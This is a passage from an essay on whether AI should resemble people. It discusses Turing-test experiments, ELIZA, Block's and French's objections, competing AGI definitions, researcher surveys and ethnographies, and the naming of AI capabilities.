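A machine wins when the interrogator picks it as the human over the real person, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would win half its games. With the persona, all three newer models won at least half their games or fell short by a margin that was not statistically significant. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate was not significantly higher than ELIZA's.

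Jones and Bergen argue that the need for a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions and a developer could build in the same behaviour with further training. That seems right about the ability to pass. But the instructions without a persona already described the game and the model's goal, and the model still failed to work out how to seem human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen likewise says that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

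A later experiment in Finland gave a similar result. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that in 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, though, judges who could spot the machine 60 per cent of the time might easily have produced the same figures.

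GPT-4.5's result is the strangest, because a machine that wins 73 per cent of its games is not strictly indistinguishable from a person. An interrogator who knew about the result could reverse every verdict and be right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of what people and machines are like, and some real people fit that idea poorly. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

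The interrogators' methods support this explanation. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing had imagined questions about chess and arithmetic. The reasons they gave for their choices were most often about style, such as a typo. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a witness human was that the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game now tests how human-like a witness seems, and that intelligence alone no longer makes a machine seem human.

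### Why training on human text produces resemblance

Language models have an advantage in this game because their first stage of training is a kind of imitation. Suppose that people who write "I was so tired that I" go on to write "fell" 40 per cent of the time. Training scores the model's predictions on many such passages with the same logarithmic measure that Binz and colleagues used for Centaur. The average score is best when the model's probabilities equal the real frequencies, which here means giving "fell" a probability of 40 per cent. If the model always favoured the most elegant continuation, its score would suffer whenever somebody wrote a clumsy one.

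The same pressure applies to slang, exaggeration, popular misconceptions and spelling mistakes. Nobody has to plan these mistakes, whereas the programmer of Turing's machine would have had to plan its wrong sums. The model also learns how people write about experiences it has never had. In Jones and Bergen's games, questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective at telling the model from a person. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the training text contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

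Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, which makes it less like the average writer. It becomes polite, thorough and willing to admit that it is a machine. The persona probably works by countering this training and making the model write like a kind of person whose writing is plentiful online.

We should therefore expect a language model's writing to resemble people's but, as with Centaur, we can learn little from the resemblance about how the model works.

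### ELIZA, Block's machine and French's questions

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist. The program looks for a keyword in what the user typed, cuts the sentence up around it, swaps "my" for "your" and puts the pieces into a ready-made reply. If someone types "I am unhappy", it can reply with a question about how long they have been unhappy. If it finds no keyword, it gives a stock reply such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

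If people respond like this to a program that only rearranges their own words, a test that relies on their judgement may measure little except gullibility. The best answer to this worry is a control, and Jones and Bergen used ELIZA as one. It lost about three-quarters of its short games and 83 per cent of its long ones, so the interrogators were not simply guessing. Many who took ELIZA for the human had reasons, such as that an AI would not be so rude. ELIZA was too primitive to match their idea of how AI behaves.

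In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could talk as well as any person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because its programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

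Nobody could build the machine, because it would have to store a reply to every plausible message, and there are too many even for a single exchange. Messages in Jones and Bergen's game could have up to 300 characters. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which implies something like 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible messages of that length. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

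Block knew that the machine was impractical, but he argued that it is logically possible. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber gave what is probably the best reply in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He argued that if we know a machine is far too small to contain such a table, its success in a long enough conversation is good evidence that it can produce sensible replies to messages nobody prepared it for. Llama's weights take up less than a terabyte, so it must compute its replies by some method far more compact than Block's table.

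If intelligence depends partly on how behaviour is produced, Block was still right that behaving intelligently and being intelligent mean different things. This is no objection to the concept of human-like *behaviour*, because Block's machine behaves in a completely human-like way.

The cognitive scientist Robert French made the opposite objection in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), arguing that the test is too hard for anything except a human being. He proposed questions such as how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" for a glamorous film star, on a scale from 0 to 10. The interrogator would first ask a large number of people, then put the same questions to both witnesses and see whose answers came closer to theirs. People answer from associations they are hardly aware of, built up over a lifetime, and French thought that a machine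 could match them only if it had experienced the world as we do.

French compared the Turing test to a test for flight devised by islanders who have only ever seen seagulls fly. Something passes if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar, so aeroplanes, bats and other birds would fail. French argued that the Turing test likewise detects only human intelligence.

The claim about experience now looks doubtful. Few people have written about anyone called Flugly, but people have written "ugly" many millions of times, and a model trained on that text could learn the association without a body or a childhood. French accepted in a 2012 article for *Science* that huge collections of data might make the test worth considering again. But Jones and Bergen's results don't show that today's models would pass French's version, because an interrogator with survey statistics would be a far tougher judge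 than a student with five minutes to chat.

The seagull argument, however, has held up well. It fits Jones and Bergen's conclusion that the game tests human-likeness. It also implies that failing the game is weak evidence against a machine's intelligence, so measuring a machine's capability requires a different test.

### Rival definitions of human-level intelligence

The oldest approach is to judge machines by the jobs they can do. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, credit the AI researcher Nils Nilsson with perhaps the most explicit version, in which the goal is to build machines that can do every job people are paid to do. Nilsson called this the employment test and proposed measuring progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires less breadth but better performance, defining *artificial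 general intelligence* (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

"Most" is ambiguous in definitions like these. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later wished they had said whether they meant most of the professions on a list or the professions that most people work in. A machine that could do only the work of farmers, drivers and shop assistants would cover few of the professions on a list but a much larger share of workers.

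Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that definitions based on economic value reduce a complicated scientific and social question to money. According to Subasioglu and Subasioglu, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly uses a later version of such a definition, which treats AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems have generated $100 billion in profit. The objection is stronger against this version because a company could earn that much from a product without general intelligence.

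In *Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed a grid instead of a single threshold. One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other ranks performance against people: "emerging" systems are about as good as an unskilled person, "competent" ones reach the median of skilled adults, "expert" ones the 90th percentile, "virtuoso" ones the 99th, and "superhuman" ones outperform everybody. The group deliberately left out how a system gets its results. The grid has the advantage that someone can use it, without contradiction, to rate a system as superhuman at chess and incapable of anything else.

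Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do without people altogether. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, where an agent is anything that chooses actions on the basis of what it has observed so far.
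- μ is one environment, such as a game or a maze, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward is at most 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.

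The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards in every environment and gives simple environments more weight. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about 1 in a million. There are more long programs than short ones, so an agent can't score highly by mastering a handful of simple games. But it gets very little credit for skill in any one complicated environment. Human society is a very complicated environment, so the ability to hold a conversation in Finnish adds almost nothing to the score.

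No algorithm can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of a machine or a person, or use the formula to tell whether one equals the other. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a perverse choice of language can give a sensible agent a low score and a useless one a high score. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give universal intelligence as an example of a definition that presents a choice of values as neutral. The choice of language is one way values can enter the definition.

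François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that all measures of skill have the same weakness, because a developer can raise a system's skill with more training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. If two students reach the same standard in chess, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence. Subasioglu and Subasioglu similarly argue that benchmarks measure "the joint product of capacity and exposure". A system gets the same score whether it fails because it can't do the task or because it wasn't exposed to the material.

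Chollet's ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that should be new to everyone. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reports that when the third version came out in March 2026, people scored 100 per cent and the leading models less than 1 per cent.

The most detailed proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), uses the tests that psychologists give to people. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of research on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got 10 out of 10 for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning about new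 problems, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this approach stops a developer from passing by choosing the tests that suit its system, because the theory fixed the list of abilities before anyone argued about AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues still had to choose the weights, and they accept that other weights would be reasonable. They also warn against relying on the total score, since a system could score 90 per cent and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next.

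Nearly all these definitions build something human into the yardstick, but they differ in what it is.

| Definition | What it measures | What it takes from people |
|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Share of paid jobs a machine can do | The list of jobs, many of which suit human bodies |
| OpenAI's charter | Superiority at most valuable work | What people will pay for |
| DeepMind's levels | Rank among skilled adults | The spread of human performance |
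| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Nothing in the formula itself |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new skills | The basic knowledge assumed at the start, such as that objects persist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Scores on ten abilities | The division of the mind into those abilities |

The definition in the last row goes furthest towards requiring a system to be organised like a person. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model makes up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading an enormous text, although an employer doesn't care whether a bookkeeper remembers last month's invoices or looks them up. They object partly because rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down over days or weeks of work. But they also say they want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, and not just whether it can do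 tasks that call on them. Their score therefore partly measures human-like organisation, even though they present it as a definition of human-level AI.

### One system, several verdicts

GPT-5 did much better on some of these measures than on others. With a persona, it beat real people at seeming human in 59 per cent of 15-minute games. On the psychologists' tests, it scored a little over halfway to AGI. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested it and other systems on the *Remote Labor Index*, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects.

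A year later, the best agents do far better. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent on the same index.

The system doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It succeeds on fewer than half of the index's projects, and the index counts matching human work as a success, while the charter requires the machine to outperform people. The index also leaves out a great deal of valuable work that can't be delivered as a computer file. The system fails Nilsson's test too if the goal is to do every job, but Nilsson's measure, the fraction of jobs a machine can do, would show a big improvement since 2025.

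A score of 41.3 per cent is more impressive than it sounds when measured against a typical freelancer, as Müller and Bostrom's definition suggests. Two equally good freelancers would each match or beat the other at least half the time, so a machine exactly as good as a typical freelancer would score somewhere above 50 per cent, not 100, provided that the professionals who set the standard were typical themselves.

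DeepMind's grid rates narrow and general performance in separate columns, and the leading models rate differently in each. The evaluation group METR reported in November 2026 that AI models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding and optimisation tasks, which would make the leading models at least "competent" in that narrow field. On the freelance projects, which are more varied, Fable 5.2 appears to be approaching "competent" in the general column.

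Chollet's definition takes into account how much training Fable 5.2 needed to reach its score, which the Remote Labor Index doesn't measure. Language models are trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and this counts against them under his definition, however well they work. Fable 5.2 could complete every project on the index and still score no more than 90 per cent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if, like GPT-5, it can't store new long-term memories.

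In a *Nature* article discussed by Subasioglu and Subasioglu, Chen and colleagues argue that frontier language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. They argue that performance should decide the matter, even though nobody can explain in detail where the models' abilities came from. Someone who rejects their conclusion may agree with them about everything the models can do but want a different standard.

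### Level without likeness, and likeness without level

A machine can be human-level without being human-like, whether it is a pocket calculator adding numbers or a system doing broad professional work. When Fable 5.2 completes a project to a professional standard, the client doesn't need to know whether it took the same steps as a professional or could pass for one in conversation. Ability can even make a machine less human-like, as it did for the witnesses in Jones and Bergen's games who knew too much.

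Müller and Bostrom seem to disagree that behaving like a person and performing as well as one are independent. They remark that a machine able to do most human professions would very likely be able to pass a Turing test. They may well be right, because many professions require judging how people talk, and acting requires imitating it. If "human-level" means able to do everything people can do, then it includes the ability to seem human on request, and the two concepts are no longer fully independent. But a machine that can pass for a person when asked may behave quite differently the rest of the time. We also can't infer anything definite about the process behind its behaviour from its ability to pass, as Block's machine shows.

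A machine can also behave like a person without performing as well as one. GPT-5 came close to this in 2025, when it could pass for a person for a quarter of an hour but could do hardly any of the freelance work. Similarly, a machine that thought and behaved exactly like a four-year-old would be human-like in both senses but couldn't do an accountant's job.

A perfect copy of a skilled adult would have that adult's skills. But designers have only ever made systems that resemble people in some respects, and whether the resemblance brings any ability with it depends on which respects those are.

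Dietrich and colleagues think designers should be wary of giving machines a human psychology. They complain that people who talk about human-like AI often fail to distinguish intelligence, the ability to solve problems, from the rest of our psychology, such as motives and fears. A machine with a human psychology could suffer and would probably be afraid of dying, and they consider it immoral to build one out of curiosity or to get work done. They also ask why anyone would want to duplicate human intelligence when there is no shortage of humans. They would prefer machines that are good at what people are bad at, but that are deliberately given one human trait, the motivation to work as part of a team. Such a machine would need to understand how people think, including the mistakes they make, so it could ask the right person for help.

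## What AI researchers say they mean by intelligence

The definitions compared above come from people who set out to define intelligence. Most researchers never define it in print, so someone has to ask them what they mean by it or watch them work.

### A survey of 303 researchers

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 people in fields such as machine learning, linguistics and neuroscience, who completed a questionnaire between November 2024 and January 2025. They ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of the word "intelligence", and then the ones they thought current language models lacked. The main analysis covers ten criteria, each of which came with a one-line explanation.

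| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new types of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning (logical inference) | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
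| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with an environment | 45% | 43% |
| Embodiment (being in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

The most popular criteria describe abilities. A system could generalise and adapt by any method. Reasoning sounds more like a process, but if it only means logical inference, Wang's theorem-prover was reasoning in 1960. Far fewer respondents chose criteria that would make a machine resemble a living creature. Embodiment was chosen by 23 per cent and consciousness by 35 per cent, though Højer and colleagues listed consciousness without a definition and left it out of the main analysis.

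The choice of criteria hardly varied with field, occupation or career stage. This agreement is real but may be superficial, because respondents chose from a ready-made list. Højer and colleagues acknowledge that terms like "reasoning" have no clear definition and may mean different things to different people.

Respondents disagreed about what to call intelligent. Only 29 per cent said that current language models were intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected future systems based on similar technology to be. Some 56 per cent of students called the current systems intelligent, compared with 48 per cent of postdoctoral researchers and 23 per cent of senior researchers. These groups had chosen much the same criteria for intelligence, so they probably disagreed about what counts as meeting the criteria or about how well the models meet them. When respondents picked the intelligent entities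 from a list, more chose ants than chatbots based on language models, and more chose those chatbots than amoebas.

The figures in the last column of the table are easy to misread, because respondents who left a box unticked didn't necessarily think the models had the ability in question. For example, 47 per cent didn't tick embodiment as something ChatGPT lacks, although it has no body.

Only 16.2 per cent of respondents said that creating intelligent technology was one of their goals. Far more wanted to add to scientific knowledge (72.5 per cent) or make something useful (58.1 per cent), and they could choose more than one answer. Those who wanted to create intelligent technology were modestly more likely to call language models intelligent. People impressed by current systems may take up the goal, or people with the goal may be easier to impress, but the survey can't distinguish these explanations.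 Oddly, respondents who gave "artificial intelligence" as their main field were among the most sceptical, and about 73 per cent of them rejected the claim that language models are intelligent.

Højer and colleagues recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts. Of the 303 respondents, 240 worked or studied at universities and 59 worked in industry, and most were in Europe or North America. Højer and colleagues suspect that 16.2 per cent is too high, because a survey about intelligence attracts people who care about it. That seems likely among academics. But the companies that openly aim at general intelligence were barely represented, and more responses from their staff would presumably have raised the figure.

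The date matters even more, because respondents were judging the systems of late 2024. AI agents have since become far better at the freelance projects described above, so a new survey might not find 29 per cent again.

### Rules or scale, tool or coworker

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews in which AI professionals could answer at length. Thirty took place in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and 27 in 2023, after it. Thirteen people took part in both rounds. Most participants were managers, data scientists, researchers or engineers whom the first author had found through LinkedIn events, so they were closer to commercial work than Højer's respondents. Interviews like these show which views exist but not how common they are.

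One debate was about whether to build systems top-down, from rules that experts write, or bottom-up, by letting abilities emerge from more data and computing power. A participant called Darius expected the bottom-up approach to win, whether or not that was a good thing: "we're probably going to keep pushing for the scale". Another, Diana, said her colleagues "just want to predict, predict, predict", and complained that models trained on past data had failed during the pandemic because they had learned correlations and not causes.

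This looks like a new version of the dispute between simulation and engineering that Newell described, but it divides people differently. Wang wrote every rule of his program by hand, and it worked nothing like a student. Psychologists have used neural networks, which learn from data, as models of human memory and perception. Diana objected that nobody can explain or properly test what such systems have learned. That objection would apply equally if the systems worked like people.

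Participants also debated mind, and whether an AI system is more like a tool or a coworker. Many were uneasy about the question. "We don't know what is going to happen," Roberto said in 2021, because "we want to recreate something similar to us that is not us". In 2023, Raymond was willing to call a chatbot "an early proto-entity", while Sergio thought it was still a tool and that the word "coworker" was "more a marketing ploy".

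Anthis and colleagues observe that people tend to place AI systems on a single line from tool to coworker, although other researchers treat the user's autonomy and the machine's autonomy as separate. Using a single line also confuses autonomy with resemblance to a person. A self-driving car acts on its own for hours without seeming like a person, and a chatbot that acts only when someone types a message may seem very much like one.

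Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI laboratory, thought even a superintelligent system would be so unlike us that "you can't put yourself in its shoes". In his view, then, intelligence far above the human level did not make a system human-like.

Participants also described their work differently to different listeners. Meera told her family that she sells data, and Deepak let his family believe that his work was similar to his uncles' software jobs. These simplifications are harmless, but researchers also have to describe their work to funders and reviewers, and their jobs may depend on how they describe it.

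### What researchers tell funders, colleagues and visitors

Sociologists and anthropologists have spent long periods in AI laboratories, where they could compare what researchers said to different people. For *Thinking science with thinking machines*, Hoffman (2015) followed two laboratories in the same American computer science department from 2004 to 2007 and recorded more than 200 meetings. Researchers in each laboratory thought that they were doing "real AI" and that the other laboratory was not.

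The first, which Hoffman calls the Deep Reasoning Group, built programs that reason by analogy. One of its students told him that its head, Derek, cared about how any thinking agent uses analogy. This aim is broader than cognitive simulation because it includes thinkers that aren't human. The second, the Clever Minds Lab, worked closely with companies and built systems that find information for people. Its head, Charles, said that he and his co-director used to have a "religion", a favourite theory of reasoning, but gave it up for "things that work".

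Charles argued against his neighbours that a theory of intelligence is worth little if the systems based on it break down outside the laboratory. Donald, a researcher in Derek's group, objected just as strongly to the commercial systems he had once built, which he called "AI-lite", because they used familiar techniques to do a job and nobody learned anything about intelligence from them.

Much of Derek's funding came from DARPA, the American military's research agency. "DARPA wants metrics, not adjectives," he told his group before a meeting about a program that solved mechanical puzzles. In one puzzle, the program had to work out which of two acrobats would find it easier to balance. It did this by comparing the puzzle with a known case in which a longer pole helped. To get a number that DARPA would trust, Derek took questions from a standard aptitude test for engineers and kept them unseen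 in a drawer, so that nobody could program in the answers.

The program got 70 per cent right, but only when group members who knew the system well entered the drawings. Hoffman suggests that using the software may have trained them as much as they trained it. The group published the results and said the goal was to perform at an expert level on the whole test. Readers could tell very little from the score alone about how much of the intelligence was the program's.

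One audience could also find the same work too practical while another found it too theoretical. DARPA stopped funding an earlier project of Donald's because it was too applied, although he considered it basic research. Charles complained that reviewers wanted high risk and dismissed his proposals as "really applied" because he said he could make them work. When a visitor from a military contractor asked whether his laboratory used artificial intelligence, a student replied, "That's a loaded question!" and then said that they used AI as a toolbox.

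Researchers have good reasons to choose the label "AI" carefully. Berman, Williams and Cohen (2025), in *The benefits of being between (many) fields*, draw on 90 interviews and point out that being accepted as an AI researcher can bring money and prestige. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 specialists in the UK between 2017 and 2019. The specialists acknowledged that they disagreed about what AI is, and some doubted that anyone could define it. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate their promises slightly to get funding, even though they worried that hype would harm their research by raising expectations too high.

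Hype can cost researchers money. An anthropologist who attended AI conferences in 2023 reports in Anthropology News that a computational linguist lost a grant because, according to a reviewer, "language has been solved". The anthropologist found that computational linguists treated language as a system of words with fixed meanings, and regarded tone of voice and gesture as distractions. Anthropologists think words have no meaning without a social setting. People who disagree about what language is will disagree about whether a machine has mastered it, even if they agree about everything the machine can do.

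Researchers in some laboratories hardly seem to consider the question of intelligence. An ethnographer's account in CaMP Anthropology describes how an applied machine learning group chose the subject of its next report. The members nominated topics on a whiteboard and narrowed them down together. A technique from the 1990s was a strong candidate because companies had recently found uses for it and it worked easily with newer software. This fits Højer's finding that far more researchers want to make something useful than something intelligent.

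### Wishful mnemonics

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott complained that people in his field can use words that mislead themselves as well as their funders. He wrote that AI had always been on the border of respectability, and that its members folded "the cloak of Science" about themselves in public while privately taking pride in exploring weird ideas.

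In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds people what a part of a program is for. McDermott's example was a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The researcher is supposed to show that the program understands something, but choosing that name assumes it does. In the passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements part of understanding. He also thought the General Problem Solver had caused needless excitement, and its makers should have called it the "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

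The joke is a little unfair to Newell and Simon, who did compare their program with a person step by step, but that one comparison was far from enough to justify the program's name.

McDermott's advice can be used to test current terms. Højer and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its o1 models, which "think before they answer". Such a model writes a *reasoning trace*, which is text that comes before the answer. Suppose we call this process G0034 instead of "thinking" and ask what anyone can show about it. These models solve more hard problems when they write more text first, plausibly because the network performs further computation for every word and the words already written remain available, like rough working on a sheet of paper.

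So G0034 does something useful that thinking also does for people. But the word "think" also suggests that the steps resemble a person's and that the text accurately records how the model reached its answer, and a better score does not show either. "Thinking" is an acceptable name for extra work before an answer, but the name is not evidence of what kind of work it is.

"Learning" does better on the test, because researchers can define it as improvement with experience and measure the improvement. "Imagination" does worse. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise a 2022 paper that presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of imagination. The result would still have been interesting under a plainer name, such as "context matching", but few readers would have thought of a child inventing a story.

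A weakness of the test is that unflattering names also assume what has to be shown. Critics call language models "stochastic parrots", and Anthis and colleagues found that this image appealed to participants who were tired of hype. The name implies that the models only repeat what people have written, but a model that solves a problem nobody has solved before does not fit this description well. McDermott's G0034 avoids the problem because it implies nothing either way.

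### Why designers still want machines to resemble people

Few of Højer's respondents thought that intelligence requires a body or consciousness, and Charles's laboratory did without human-likeness. Other designers still want human-likeness, but the kind they need depends on why they want it.

Some researchers want to build human-like AI to understand the mind. This is the oldest reason, and it only justifies making the machine's process human-like. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that AI research as a whole has stopped trying to model human cognition, yet still borrows words like "intelligence" from the sciences that study it. They also say that a typical machine learning paper presents an engineering result, such as a high score, as if it confirmed a scientific hypothesis, without stating what result would have counted against that hypothesis. A designer who wants to contribute to psychology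 can meet this objection by predicting people's mistakes as well as their successes. A designer who just wants a capable machine has no reason to predict those mistakes or copy them.

Others want machines that are easier to deal with, which requires human-like behaviour. Mark, whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed, worked for a company that builds AI to respond to emotions. He said that chatbots with no empathy or way to understand emotions are "garbage" and would only leave their owners with angry customers. Daniel thought people would go on building human-like machines even if told not to, because we are "wired to do this".

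People may place too much trust in a machine that seems to care. Mark noticed that when a chatbot shows empathy, people struggle to believe it isn't human. Anthis and colleagues cite research on users who become dependent on chatbots, or whose delusions worsen as an AI companion reinforces them. Deepak had decided to "have humanlike conversation only with humans".

Mark's argument supports less resemblance to humans than he wanted. A customer service program has to recognise that a caller is angry and respond, perhaps by fetching a person, but it doesn't have to sound hurt or sympathetic. Designers also don't always aim for a human voice when they could. The anthropologist in Anthropology News volunteered to write sample answers for a project that trained a language model in more than 100 languages. When a Spanish-speaking volunteer was unsure how the model should sound, a manager advised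 them to consider what tone they would expect from an algorithm. The volunteers were teaching the model to behave like people's idea of a machine, which by then largely meant ChatGPT.

Another reason is that people need to be able to follow a machine's decisions. Simon, who sold AI systems for customer service, described them as "bits on bits on bits on bits" that nobody understood or took responsibility for as a whole. If a machine made decisions by the same steps as a doctor or loan officer, people in those jobs could presumably check its decisions.

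Designers tried something close to this with *expert systems*, which attracted heavy investment in the 1980s. Researchers called knowledge engineers interviewed a specialist, such as a doctor, and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules. The resulting system could list the rules behind its conclusions. But many expert systems failed in practice, and the anthropologist Diana Forsythe, who spent years among their builders, thought the builders' assumptions were partly to blame.

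Her article *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) describes how selectively knowledge engineers used the word "work". They counted writing programs as work but tended to leave out the meetings, messages and conversations that filled much of their day. They studied their experts just as selectively, asking how they solved problems and recording the answers, so they missed much of what the experts actually did. The resulting systems were prone to fail suddenly when a real situation went beyond their rules, which was called "falling off the knowledge cliff".

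The failure is a serious objection to copying people in order to make machines easier to understand. People can't fully report how they make decisions, so a machine built from experts' reports will be easy to follow but may leave out what made the experts good. A method also doesn't have to be human-like to be easy to follow. If a bank scores loan applicants by adding up points for income, savings and missed payments, anyone can check its decisions by hand, although no loan officer thinks that way. If the aim is to check decisions, it makes more sense to ask for a method that people can follow than for one that they use themselves.

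### Should general intelligence be the goal?

Wanting a machine to have general intelligence is different from wanting it to resemble a person, but nobody has settled what either goal means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's guiding goal.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' main complaint is that the term "AGI" makes researchers, journalists and companies think they agree, when they hold quite different views about what to build and why. They argue that vague goals also lead to bad science, because it is hard to show that a system has failed to achieve something nobody has defined. And promising that a tool will be able to do anything lets its makers put off deciding what it is for. They call this "generality debt", since somebody will have to make those decisions later, when they are harder to make. They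 add that so much money and computing power now goes into one approach that other promising ideas may get too little, as neural networks did for decades.

They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them by different routes, and give more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them. They accept that better definitions might solve some of the problems, and credit DeepMind's levels with separating disagreements that others treat as one. But they think people mainly want AGI as a single vision to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the term will encourage hype however carefully anyone defines it.

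The obvious reply is that aiming at generality has worked. Companies trained language models on all kinds of text, without deciding what the models were for, and got systems that write programs, translate and complete a large share of freelance projects. Pursuing each of those goals separately might well have taken longer. The history of neural networks can also support this reply, because it shows that a field can be wrong to abandon an ambitious idea when experts doubt it.

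This is a good defence of building general systems, but a weaker one of using AGI to decide what counts as progress, because the evidence that the approach works comes from specific tests, such as how many projects a client would accept. Højer's figures suggest that most researchers, at least in universities, never adopted AGI as a goal, so the criticism applies mainly to the companies, which have most of the computing power.

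Leading figures in the field disagree about whether "general" is the right word for intelligence. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who had long led AI research at Meta, said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, and seems general to us only because we can't imagine the problems that are beyond us. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was plainly wrong and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. No finite system can be best at everything, but Hassabis thought a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He pointed out that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess and airliners.

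LeCun replied that a brain can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, and if a task is to say yes or no to each pattern, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. At 32 bits per connection, it can be in at most about 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) states, far fewer than the number of tasks. He granted that a person with unlimited pens and paper could compute anything computable, but said that this would be hopelessly inefficient for most problems.

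The calculation is right, but almost all of those tasks are arbitrary lists of yes-or-no answers with no pattern, which nobody would ever want to perform. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight partly for this reason. If "general" means able to learn most things people have a use for, the brain can still reasonably be called general.

LeCun thought the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objected to using "general" to mean "human-level". He was largely right, because Hassabis has often described AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. Hassabis chose that standard because the human brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. This is a reason to measure what a machine should be able to do against what people can do, but it leaves open whether the machine should do it in the same way.

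## Chess and Go programs that won without human methods

Experiments can partly settle whether a machine has to work as people do to perform as well as they do, and researchers have run them for longest on board games. For decades some programmers tried to make machines choose moves as human players do, while others relied on the machine's speed. The programs that relied on speed won at draughts and chess. Go needed a different method, which didn't copy human thinking either.

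### Why chess seemed to need thought

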